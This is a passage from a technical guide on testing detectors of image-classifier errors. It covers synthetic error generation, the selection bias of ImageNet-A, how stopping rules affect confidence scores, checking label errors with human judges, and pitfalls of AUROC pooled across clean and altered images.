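Maryam and colleagues tested classifiers of handwritten digits (99.46% accuracy, the closest to the running example), house numbers (95.20%), CIFAR-10 (86.38%) and ImageNet (75.00%). For ImageNet, they used only the classes teddy bear and pizza. Each generator supplied 100 starting images per task. Two people then chose the class each error showed, or answered that it did not belong to the task. In total, 364 people took part.

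The table shows results for the larger of two initial step sizes. Each cell gives the number of errors, how many of them both people considered valid images for the task, and how many of those still showed the labelled class.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
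| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

The search succeeded for nearly every starting image that the classifier got right. Most differences in the first number come from how many starting images the classifier got right, since it recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears. With the smaller step size, the search found far fewer errors on digits: 4 with the VAE, 8 with the GAN and 44 with the diffusion model.

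Most of the errors on digits were unusable. Even with the GAN, only 42 of 96 were valid and still showed the right digit. At that rate, an evaluator who wants 300 usable errors needs about 714 starting images, and people have to check about 690 results. The diffusion model was the best choice for CIFAR-10 and gave the most usable errors on ImageNet, but it did worst on digits. It was also slow, averaging 27 rounds of 25 images per search on digits. At almost a second per image, that is about 11 minutes if the program generates the images one at a time. Only 12 of 87 errors were usable, so each usable error took over an hour. A GAN search took about two seconds.

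Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make the images less valid or change their labels more often, but the diffusion model's results on house numbers may be an exception. There, 15 of 66 errors were usable with the smaller step and only 4 of 95 with the larger one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the usable share rose slightly, from 29 of 78 to 37 of 87. An evaluator should therefore try both step sizes in a pilot and have people check the results before making hundreds of images.

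### Newer generators

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, use the classifier's gradients instead of random mutations. Their method, HyNeA, generates an image from noise and checks that the classifier recognises it. It then attaches an auxiliary network to the diffusion model and trains that network separately for each image. If $A$ is the first image, $B$ the altered one and $t$ a chosen wrong class, the training minimises

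$$L = \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - B_i)^2} \; - \; \ln p_t(B)$$

The first term keeps the pixels close to the original, and the second decreases as the classifier assigns more probability to the wrong class. Training stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the image.

HyNeA found errors every time on ten ImageNet classes and three classifiers, including a large vision transformer. It needed about 17 to 25 trials per error, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry, a GAN-based search. People judged that 79% of HyNeA's images still showed the labelled class, against 29% for Mimicry and 46% for GIFTbench, a search that mutates the latent points of a diffusion model. Weissl and colleagues gave Mimicry the same objective, so the objective alone cannot explain HyNeA's advantage over it. The human check was small. Twenty people rated 20 HyNeA images and only four from GIFTbench. Even if 79% is accurate,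 about one in five of HyNeA's errors would be unusable.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, which generates images without a search. It moves at most halfway along a line in latent space from a starting image to an image of another class, and produces one new image. On a digit classifier with 99.04% accuracy, the prediction changed for 2,982 of 10,000 images, a much higher rate than the classifier's own error rate. But a point halfway between a 4 and a 9 may no longer be a 4, and nobody checked the labels. Duan and colleagues do not treat every changed prediction as an error. The images also came from only 100 starting images, so they count as at most 200 independent errors at the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier for corrupted photographs.

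An alternative is to limit how far a GAN's latent points can vary. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested this on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. Mixing two latent points, with a binary search for the best mixture, produced more errors than choosing restricted points at random, and the images were more varied and more often valid.

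### Text prompts and rendered scenes

An evaluator can also describe the change in words, for example by asking a diffusion model for a teddy bear in a snowy car park. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models to make images of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, and found that these images lowered the accuracy of various vision models by up to 60%.

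Prompting an image generator without a search can produce few failures. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) generated road scenes to test a program that locates objects, and 6.58% of the images caused failures. That matches 5 of the 76 images in its comparison of failures and successes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. The comparison found no significant difference in how closely the two groups resembled the original photograph, but with five failures it could have detected only a very large difference.

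*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) points out that the generator also limits which errors an evaluator can find. If the generator rarely produces images of birds from behind, the test will contain few errors on such images, even if the classifier often misclassifies them in use.

Rendered scenes give the evaluator more control. A renderer draws a 3D model of an object with a chosen camera position and lighting, so the evaluator knows what object the image contains. *MAPS* (2026) describes each scene with nine settings and searches for a combination at which an ImageNet classifier recognises the object. This confirms that the 3D model is good enough to test with, and an evaluator could then search the same settings for failures. The search also showed that classifiers often need a close camera position to recognise the object. *UNDREAM* (2025) connects a realistic simulator to a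 renderer that can compute gradients, so a search can calculate how each scene setting affects the output and adjust the settings accordingly.

Even when the evaluator knows which object was rendered, the image may not support the label, since a kettle seen from directly below may be unrecognisable. A classifier trained on photographs may also fail because the scene looks artificial. The evaluator can check for this by rendering the same object in an ordinary position. If the classifier fails there too, the unusual view is probably not the cause.

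### Keeping photographs that a classifier gets wrong

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ImageNet classifiers misclassify. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao et al., 2019) collected them from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users had tagged each photograph with one of 200 classes. A wrong prediction on one of them is a real error, but the set is far from a random sample of real errors.

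To build ImageNet-A, "Natural Adversarial Examples" ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph and discarded the photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the true class a probability above 15%. Some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, were very common, so the paper kept at most 15 photographs of each. The final step was picking clear photographs of a single class by hand. For dragonflies, 8,925 of 81,413 downloaded photographs passed the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 were chosen from those. The paper estimates that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

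A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of the images correctly, although classifiers usually get at least about 90% right on ordinary images of the same classes. Other networks also did badly, so many of the failures are shared. But ResNet-152 reached 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%. DeiT-base may be a better classifier, but the way the images were selected would favour it even if it were not.

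Suppose that classifiers A and B each misclassify 5,000 photographs out of 100,000, and that 3,000 of these are the same. If an evaluator keeps only the photographs that A gets wrong, A's accuracy on this set is 0% and B's is 40%, although the two are equally accurate on the full 100,000. The set also omits the 2,000 errors that only B makes. A detector for B would be tested only on the errors that B shares with A, and might look better or worse than it is. To test a detector, the evaluator should therefore filter with the classifier that the detector will monitor. The resulting set would still be unfair for comparing that classifier with others.

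Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects in language tasks. They used each of 18 models to filter the easy questions out of four test sets. The remaining questions were especially hard for models built on the same pretrained network as the filter, and the ranking of the models depended on which model was the filter. Questions on which human labellers disagreed were also overrepresented. The effects may differ for images. Hendrycks and colleagues note that filtered language examples had not transferred reliably between models, whereas their photographs did.

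Even when the right classifier does the filtering, the 15% rule still excludes some real errors. For example, it excludes an image if the classifier gives 0.48 to a wrong class and 0.45 to the correct class. ImageNet-A therefore lacks near misses for the classifiers that filtered it. A search that stops at the first error has the opposite problem of producing almost only near misses.

### How the stopping rule decides the result

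When a search stops at the first error, the wrong class has only just overtaken the right one. Let $g$ be its lead in probability and $r$ the total probability of all other classes. The two leading probabilities are then MSP and MSP $-\ g$, and everything sums to one, so

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1 - r + g}{2} \le \frac{1+g}{2}$$

For the 4 that the classifier took for a 9, $g$ is 0.04 and $r$ is 0.02, which gives an MSP of 0.51. Smaller search steps tend to make $g$ smaller, which brings MSP down toward one half or below. Large steps can go well past the boundary and produce a more confident error. Some methods aim for low confidence. For example, Mimicry, introduced in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), searches for images that receive nearly equal probabilities for two classes.

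An accurate classifier is rarely this unsure when it is right, so MSP separates such errors from correct predictions almost perfectly. A search that continues until the classifier is confident in the wrong answer produces errors that are hard to separate by MSP. To see how much this can matter, suppose ten correct predictions have MSPs of 0.999, 0.998, 0.995, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. The table compares them with three invented sets of five errors.

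| Source of the errors | MSP of the five errors | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 0.985, 0.93, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Search stops at the first error | 0.53, 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Search requires an MSP above 0.99 | 0.9995, 0.997, 0.996, 0.994, 0.992 | 0.20 |

Now suppose a distance-based detector has an AUROC of 0.80 on all three sets, slightly better than MSP on real errors. If the evaluator stops each search at the first error, MSP looks perfect. If the evaluator searches for confident errors, MSP looks worse than random. The evaluator could therefore change which detector ranks higher by changing the stopping rule.

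Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, observed this collapse of MSP in practice. They altered images with an attack whose confidence setting is the lead in logits that the wrong class must have. At a setting of 8, the wrong class gets at least $e^8$, or about 3,000, times the probability of any other class. As they raised the setting on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of MSP fell to about 0.5 or lower. On ImageNet, raising the setting from 0 to 8 significantly impaired MSP but hardly changed the size of the alteration.

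An evaluator can move every image a fixed distance, as LATTE does, instead of stopping at the boundary, and keep all the resulting errors. As with a fixed covered share, this produces errors with a range of confidence. But moving an image further also makes its true label more likely to change. A few more steps might raise the probability of "9" from 0.51 to 0.95, and by then the image may really look like a 9. The most confident "errors" on such a path are therefore also the most likely to be correct predictions with outdated labels.

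The evaluator could also match the confidence of real errors by taking their MSPs from an older test set, drawing one at random for each image and continuing the search until it reaches that value. This would give the synthetic errors a realistic spread of MSP, but the AUROC of MSP would follow directly from the values the evaluator put in, so it would not be an independent result. The report of the test should state which rule the evaluator used and show the distribution of MSP among the errors.

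### Why imperceptible changes are a poor substitute

The attack in the study by Bahat and colleagues is an adversarial perturbation, which changes each pixel too slightly for people to see. Such perturbations are appealing for testing because they can fool even very accurate classifiers and the image's label almost certainly still holds, but the resulting errors have a different cause from everyday mistakes.

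A simplified classifier shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of the $n$ pixel values, with weights $w_i$, and each pixel may change by at most $\eta$. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each change so that it lowers the score, and the effects add up to $\eta\sum_i |w_i|$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their typical effect is $\eta\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. If all weights have the same magnitude, the attacker's changes have $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of random ones. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, that is a factor of about 388.

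Sensor noise and bad weather do not depend on a network's weights, so they would almost never produce such a pattern. Everyday mistakes usually have causes that people can see, such as an unusual angle, a misleading background or a resemblance to another class. Weissl and colleagues likewise argue that imperceptible perturbations rarely correspond to realistic failures.

The difference matters for error detectors too. Bahat and colleagues built a detector that compares a classifier's outputs on an image and its mirror image, and flags the prediction if they differ too much. On ImageNet images altered at the higher confidence setting, its AUROC was close to 1. On real ImageNet errors, it was 0.852, only slightly above MSP's 0.842. Mirroring probably disrupts an attack's finely tuned pattern, whereas an animal in an unusual pose is just as hard to recognise when mirrored. An evaluator who used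 only adversarial errors would have expected a much larger improvement over MSP than the detector achieved on real errors. Adversarial perturbations are still the right test if the operator expects attacks on the classifier.

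## Checking that each error is truly an error

An apparent error is a prediction that disagrees with the image's label. Usually the classifier has made a mistake, but sometimes the original label was wrong, or the evaluator's alterations have changed what the image shows. The evaluator therefore has to separate the classifier's mistakes from the other cases before using them to compare detectors.

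People have to do at least part of the work of separating classifier errors from label errors. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) explains why with an example of two images. One is labeled 1 and the other 0, but the classifier predicts 1 for both. Either the second label is wrong, or the classifier lacks a feature that would distinguish the images. Both causes produce the same labels and predictions, so someone has to look at the image to tell which one is responsible.

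### The sorting procedure

Judges state which class or classes they see in each image, and the evaluator applies fixed rules to their answers.

| What the judges see | Conclusion | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled class but not the predicted one | The classifier is wrong | Keep as an error |
| The predicted class but not the labelled one | The label is wrong | Count as a correct prediction |
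| Only some third class | The classifier and the label are both wrong | Correct the label, keep as an error |
| An object that fits several classes, including the predicted one | The image is ambiguous | Report separately |
| No recognisable class | The image is unanswerable | Report separately |

If a digit could be a 4 or a 9, it is unclear whether the answer "9" is an error, but "7" is clearly an error even though nobody can say which of the two is correct.

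An image may also contain several objects. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used vision-language models to search for missing labels. In datasets with few classes, a second label usually reflected doubt about what a single object was, such as a digit with estimated probabilities of 54% for "9" and 46% for "4". In datasets with many classes, it more often referred to a second object, such as a man in a picture labelled "forest". A classifier that answers "man" for that picture has named something that is there. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) counts any class present in the image as correct. An evaluator can do the same unless the application needs the classifier to name the most prominent object.

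For synthetic errors, the judges should also check the label of the original photograph, because a wrong label carries over to every altered copy. If the evaluator applies all 75 standard corruptions, one wrongly labelled photograph could produce up to 75 false errors.

### Why wrong labels matter most near the ceiling

Suppose that 10 of the 30 errors in the running example are wrong labels and that the classifier was right each time. A detector that flags all 20 true mistakes and raises no false alarms then has a measured recall of 20/30, or 67%. A worse detector that flags 15 of the true mistakes and 5 of the wrongly labelled images gets the same score. At 90% accuracy, the classifier would have 1,000 apparent errors, and the same 10 wrong labels would lower the perfect detector's measured recall by only one percentage point.

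AUROC suffers in a similar way. If a share $w$ of the apparent errors are wrong labels, then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-w)\,A_{\text{mistakes}} + w\,A_{\text{labels}}$$

where $A_{\text{mistakes}}$ is the AUROC on the true mistakes alone and $A_{\text{labels}}$ is the AUROC on the wrongly labelled images alone. A detector that treats the wrongly labelled images like any other correct predictions has an $A_{\text{labels}}$ of about 0.5. With $w = 1/3$, even a perfect detector then scores only 0.83. If two detectors differ by 0.05 on true mistakes, the measured difference shrinks to 0.033, and the evaluator needs roughly 2.25 times as many errors to detect it.

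Faulty labels could plausibly account for a third of a high-accuracy classifier's apparent errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports 15 faulty labels among the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. For 10 of those images, most human checkers agreed on a different digit. A classifier with 99.7% measured accuracy makes 30 apparent errors on this test set. If it gave the corrected digit for all 10 images, a third of those errors would be due to faulty labels.

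The table compares estimates of how many labels are wrong in three test sets.

| Test set | Northcutt and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | People labelled every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% | 0.24% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% | 0.38% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet validation set | 5.83% | 13.1% | about 12% |

Northcutt and colleagues used software to pick out suspicious labels and had people check only those, so their figures are lower bounds. Pang and colleagues combined the outputs of several vision-language models with label-cleaning software. Guo's 0.8% for CIFAR-10 is the share of labels that differ from the most common answer among about 50 people. The latest ImageNet figure comes from Volkov and colleagues, whose annotators relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch. The team also found that a third of the images show more than one class and that 3.8% show none of the thousand classes.

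These percentages depend on what counts as a wrong label. Of the 54 faulty CIFAR-10 labels that Northcutt and colleagues reported, most checkers accepted a different label for only 18. For 32, no answer had a majority, so those images belong in the ambiguous group. On ImageNet, Guo compared the work of Volkov and colleagues with an earlier relabelling and found that the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images.

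As classifiers improve, wrong labels make up more of their apparent errors. Across 66 ImageNet classifiers, Guo found that the share rose from 18% for AlexNet to 42% for the most accurate. On CIFAR-10, one of the strictest combinations of accurate classifiers left 13 images that all of them got wrong, and 7 of those had wrong labels.

Wrong labels can also hide real mistakes. About 80 CIFAR-10 test labels conflict with the most common human answer. A classifier with only 30 apparent errors on that test set must match at least 50 of those labels, and these predictions count as correct. An evaluator who checks only the apparent errors will miss them, so some of the predictions counted as correct need checking too.

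### Who judges, and how many

One person's judgement is not enough to confirm that an error is truly an error. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), one human answer was picked at random for each CIFAR-10 test image, and 5.1% of those answers were wrong. At that rate, someone who labelled all 10,000 images would make about 510 mistakes, 17 times as many as the classifier in the running example.

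If judges made mistakes independently, the majority of three would be wrong on about 0.75% of images and the majority of five on 0.12%. The true figures are probably higher, because people tend to misjudge the same images, and images that a classifier gets wrong are likely to be harder than average. Northcutt and colleagues used five judges and kept the original label if at least three saw that class. They warn that even corrections all five judges agree on are sometimes wrong.

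A reasonable rule is to start with three judges and accept a unanimous answer. If they disagree, two more judges look at the image, and the evaluator accepts an answer that at least four of the five share. Images without that level of agreement go into the ambiguous group. For 330 apparent errors and 330 correct predictions, the first round takes the judges about five and a half hours in total, at ten seconds per answer.

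Most adults can judge digits and household objects, but dog breeds or tissue samples require specialists. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, formed a panel of five to review all 676 apparent mistakes of a strong ImageNet classifier. They avoided crowd workers because the remaining mistakes were too difficult for non-experts. For each image, the panel decided whether the classifier had erred and whether the original label was correct. All five members examined the 221 predictions they classed as novel, and the panel judged the classifier correct on 140 of them. Sometimes a single member found evidence that changed the outcome, so discussion can work better than a vote for difficult classes.

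Even specialists may need information from outside the image. Volkov and colleagues had a photograph of a snake that could have been either of two nearly identical species, and they settled the label by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. In a detector test, such an image may be ambiguous even if its label is certain, because the classifier has only the pixels.

Volkov and colleagues also found that they could not write complete rules in advance. Their annotators at first marked every object they could find, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked for tiny objects. The researchers then changed the rule so that annotators marked only objects that stand out on first viewing. An evaluator should expect similar revisions and make them in a pilot, before computing any detector's score.

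### What the judges see

The judges should not know which class is the label and which is the prediction. With ten classes, the evaluator can list all ten and let the judges choose more than one. With a thousand classes, the list has to be shorter. Northcutt and colleagues offered two candidates, with example pictures of each, and also let judges answer "both" or "neither". Pang and colleagues object that two candidates are too few for ImageNet, where a third class may fit better. Guo offered AI judges the label and up to four alternatives from other classifiers, in random order and with definitions. The list should also include "none of these" and "not sure", as in the annotation tool that Volkov and colleagues built.

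For synthetic errors, the judges should also be shown the altered image without the original, since someone who has just seen a whole bird will recognise it from a wing. For the same reason, no judge should see two versions of the same photograph.

The evaluator can measure the judges' own mistakes by mixing in images with known answers. Guo gave a human annotator 30 of these, half of them with wrong labels. The annotator accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels on which they gave a definite answer, but never rejected a correct label. If $f_w$ is the share of correct labels that a judge rejects and $f_c$ the share of wrong labels that the judge accepts, the corrected share of wrong labels is

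$$p = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - f_w}{1 - f_w - f_c}$$

If this annotator rejected 7 of the 30 labels in the running example, the corrected estimate would be about 10. The formula does not identify the three missing images, so the evaluator would still need more judges to find them.

### Using AI judges and samples

Guo also tested two current vision-language models as judges and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On ImageNet images that classifiers had failed on, 86% of the models' joint rejections were right, and they found 68% of the wrong labels. But on a sample from ImageNet-A, they found only one of the 14 wrong labels the human annotator had found.

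Vision-language models may be least reliable when none of the offered classes fits the image. Pang and colleagues noticed that the models they tested often failed to answer "none" in such cases. One model, given a picture of a porcupine and a choice of reel, radiator, sunglass, car mirror and tusks, chose "reel". Vision-language models are more useful for suggesting classes that people have overlooked. Volkov and colleagues examined a set of difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, and the annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer about half the time.

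A classifier's own uncertainty is a poor substitute for human judgement about which images are ambiguous. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement on two image datasets with several human labels per image. Using the classifier's uncertainty would also be circular, because many error detectors rely on the same uncertainty.

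If there are thousands of synthetic errors, the evaluator can check a random sample and score the detectors on that sample alone. Three hundred checked errors are generally better than 3,000 unchecked ones, because more images do not remove the bias from bad labels. Evaluators who want to use the full set can reduce the number of checks by selecting the most useful labels to check. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that predicts label corrections, directs experts to the most useful images and updates a confidence interval for the final score after each check. It typically reached the target precision with far fewer checks than comparable methods.

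### Why automated validators miss lost labels

Some developers of test generators use software validators to discard invalid images. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares two such validators with human judgement, using images from five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter values inside a generative model, and DeepJanus edits a digit as a vector drawing. Each generator made 100 misclassified images for handwritten digits and 100 for house numbers, always starting from an image of a 5. All but DeepJanus also made 20 for ImageNet, always starting from an image of a pizza.

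Both validators use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier, and reject a test image if the VAE's reconstruction error is too high. Overall, the validators accepted 84% of the images.

Riccio and Tonella then recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site and gave each image to two of them. The assessors chose a class or answered that the image did not belong to the task. Each survey included one very easy image as an attention check. The researchers discarded any image on which the two assessors disagreed.

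In the table, the first number is the percentage of the remaining images that people considered valid. The second is the percentage of those valid images that still showed the original class.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
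| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

Sinvad's house-number images show how misleading a validator can be. Both validators accepted all 100 images. The human assessors agreed on 74 and considered 67 valid, but only about 6 still showed a 5. Most of the others looked like real house numbers with a different digit, so the classifier may have been right about them.

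The validators could not detect this because they never receive the expected label. A VAE learns what the training images look like across all classes. When a search turns a 5 into a neat 1, the result resembles thousands of training images, and the VAE rebuilds it accurately. The validators' decisions matched human judgements of validity 78% of the time, but that figure does not measure whether the images still match their expected labels.

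The validators also misjudged which images were valid. On ImageNet, they accepted every image, including some from Sinvad that people said contained no real object. The training photographs are so varied that the VAEs had learned to reconstruct almost any texture. On handwritten digits, one validator rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz images that people recognised, probably because of faint noise on a background that is plain black in the training set.

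Such rejections could distort a comparison of error detectors. A validator itself detects unusual images, so filtering with one removes errors that a distance-based detector would easily flag. Discarding every image on which people disagree also changes the test. On house numbers, the two assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of the images from each generator, and the discarded images probably included many ambiguous ones.

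The study used only one starting class per task, so its percentages may not apply to other classes. But Maryam and colleagues, and Weissl and colleagues, had people check images from newer generators and found that many still didn't match their intended labels.

### Whether unanswerable images belong in the test

If nobody can recognise the object in an image, for example because mud covers the lens, the classifier can only guess, and an operator would want the detector to flag the prediction. A test without such images would not reveal that a detector fails to flag these guesses. Northcutt and colleagues leave out images without an agreed label when they calculate corrected accuracy, and Volkov and colleagues leave out images with no ImageNet class. That is sensible for scoring a classifier, since no answer would be correct, but a detector can still respond correctly by flagging the image.

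The argument against including unanswerable images is that they raise the scores of detectors that are sensitive to damage. Suppose a test has 200 clear mistakes and 100 unanswerable images, and detector A responds mainly to damage.

| Images flagged | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mistakes (200) | 80 (40%) | 110 (55%) |
| Unanswerable images (100) | 100 (100%) | 60 (60%) |
| All (300) | 180 (60%) | 170 (57%) |

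A has the better combined figure, although B finds far more of the clear mistakes. An evaluator could increase A's lead as much as they liked by adding more ruined images.

If the classifier guesses correctly on an unrecognisable image, the guess counts as a correct prediction, and a detector that flags it gets a false alarm. The same happens with covered images that fit two classes. The judges should therefore also look at altered images that the classifier got right, and the evaluator should move any unrecognisable ones into the unanswerable group.

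The best solution is to report the groups separately. Recall and AUROC on clear mistakes should be the main result. For unanswerable images, the evaluator reports the share that the detector flags, whether or not the classifier's guess matched the label. The third figure is the false-alarm rate on altered images that people can still recognise and the classifier gets right, which reveals detectors that react only to damage. Many heavily covered images can belong in this group, since people in the study by Kassaw and colleagues still recognised 80% of objects that were more than half hidden.

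Ambiguous images are harder to score. If a digit could be a 4 or a 9, flagging the prediction is sensible, but accepting either answer may be harmless. When an image has many human answers, as in CIFAR-10, the evaluator can replace the failure label with the share of people who did not choose the predicted class. With only a few judges, it is simpler to calculate the results twice, counting every ambiguous prediction first as an error and then as correct. Guo did this for wrong labels in ImageNet-A, where the annotator was unsure about 60 of 200 images. Wrong labels made up 10% of the other 140, but between 7% and 37% of all 200, depending on how the unsure ones are counted. If the same detector does better under both counts, the ambiguous images do not affect the choice. If the order changes, the evaluator needs more judges or more clear mistakes before choosing.

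## Combining clean and altered images in one test

Once people have checked the synthetic errors, the evaluator has predictions on the clean originals and the altered copies. If the evaluator combines both sets in one test and calculates a single AUROC, a detector can score well merely by telling altered images from clean ones, because the classifier gets the altered ones wrong far more often.

### A detector that only notices alteration

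Suppose a test combines the 10,000 clean images from the running example, 30 of them misclassified, with 10,000 strongly altered images, 4,000 of them misclassified. Suppose also that a detector gives every altered image a higher error score than every clean one, but its scores within each set are random.

AUROC compares each of the 4,030 errors with each of the 15,970 correct predictions. There are four possible pairings.

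| Error on | Correct prediction on | Pairs | Share of pairs | Chance that the error scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Clean image | 39,880,000 | 62.0% | 1 |
| Altered image | Altered image | 24,000,000 | 37.3% | 0.5 |
| Clean image | Clean image | 299,100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Clean image | Altered image | 180,000 | 0.3% | 0 |

Multiplying the pairs by the chances and dividing by the total gives

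$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{39{,}880{,}000 + 0.5 \times 24{,}000{,}000 + 0.5 \times 299{,}100}{64{,}359{,}100} = 0.808$$

The detector therefore reaches a pooled AUROC of about 0.81, although its AUROC is only 0.5 on the clean images and 0.5 on the altered ones. A detector that ignores alteration and ranks 75% of the pairs correctly in every row of the table has a pooled AUROC of 0.75. It would therefore score lower on this test than the detector that cannot recognise errors at all.

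Milder alterations reduce the effect but do not remove it. If altering the 9,970 correctly classified images produces only 300 errors, the alteration detector still has an AUROC of 0.71. The worst design adds only the 4,000 altered images that the classifier gets wrong and leaves out the 6,000 it gets right, which raises the alteration detector's AUROC to 0.996.

Researchers who test language models have the same problem when they pool easy and hard questions. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) expresses it as

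$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both predictions come from the same group. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.38, the within-group AUROC is 0.5 and the between-group AUROC is 0.996. With $K$ groups of equal size, $\lambda$ is at most $1/K$. If an evaluator pools all 75 versions of ImageNet-C, at least 98.7% of the pairs compare images with different corruptions or severities.

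### Scoring each alteration separately

The simplest remedy is to calculate AUROC separately for each alteration and severity, so that errors on fog at severity 2 are compared only with correct predictions on fog at severity 2. This requires keeping the altered images that the classifier gets right. The alteration detector then scores 0.5 in every group. The groups should be narrow, because a detector that only measures noise could score above 0.5 in a group that mixed all five noise severities.

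The evaluator can average the results over the groups. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does this for a benchmark with four parts, because pooling the parts can reverse the ranking that two methods have within each part. Averaging also limits the precision lost by splitting the errors into groups. With 300 errors spread evenly over six corruption types, each type has 50 errors, and an AUROC of 0.90 for one type has a standard error of about 0.029. The average over the six types has a standard error of about 0.012, the same as for one group of 300 errors, if every error comes from a different photograph. The AUROC on clean images should stay separate, since it is the only one that uses real errors.

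Within-group AUROC can hide a problem with thresholds. If fog raises all error scores by the same amount, the AUROC on foggy images stays the same, but a threshold chosen on clean images will flag many more correct predictions. Threshold problems like this seem to be common in medical imaging. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) collected comparisons between patient groups from nine published studies. Only 1 of 34 differences in a model's AUROC was statistically significant, but 36 of 49 differences in recall or false-alarm rate were. Those models detect disease rather than classification errors, but Weiss and Tonella's detector of errors on corrupted digits, described earlier, had the same problem. The evaluator should also report recall and the false-alarm rate in each group at the single threshold that the operator will use.

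### When a pooled figure is appropriate

A detector sometimes has to rank images across groups. If one threshold applies to all images from a road camera, and the classifier is often wrong in fog, the detector should give foggy images higher scores. Movahhedrad and colleagues therefore recommend averaging within-group AUROCs only when people use the rankings separately within each group. For a ranking across groups, they use pooled AUROC, which has to refer to a particular mix of groups.

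Let $q_g$ be the share of images in group $g$, $\pi_g$ the classifier's error rate in that group and $p = \sum_g q_g \pi_g$ the overall error rate. If $A_{gh}$ is the chance that an error in group $g$ has a higher score than a correct prediction in group $h$, the pooled AUROC is

$$A(q) = \sum_g \sum_h \frac{q_g \pi_g}{p} \cdot \frac{q_h (1-\pi_h)}{1-p}\, A_{gh}$$

The two fractions are group $g$'s share of the errors and group $h$'s share of the correct predictions. An evaluator can measure every $A_{gh}$ once and then calculate the AUROC for any mix, without collecting new images.

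Suppose 2% of a camera's images are foggy, with a 40% error rate, and the other 98% are clear, with a 0.3% error rate. A detector that only detects fog then has a pooled AUROC of 0.86, higher than in the equal mix. In this case the score reflects a real benefit, because flagging the foggy 2% catches 73% of all errors. If fog never occurs in use, the same detector is useless. A test report should therefore state the mix and the evidence for it, and compare every detector with a rule that flags all the altered images.

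The mix of errors matters as well. If the correct predictions are fixed, AUROC is an average over the kinds of error, weighted by their shares. Suppose detector A has an AUROC 0.04 higher than detector B's on real errors, but 0.06 lower on synthetic ones. The combined figure prefers B when the synthetic share exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.06} = 40\%$$

With 30 real and 300 synthetic errors, that share is 91%, so B wins despite being worse on real errors.

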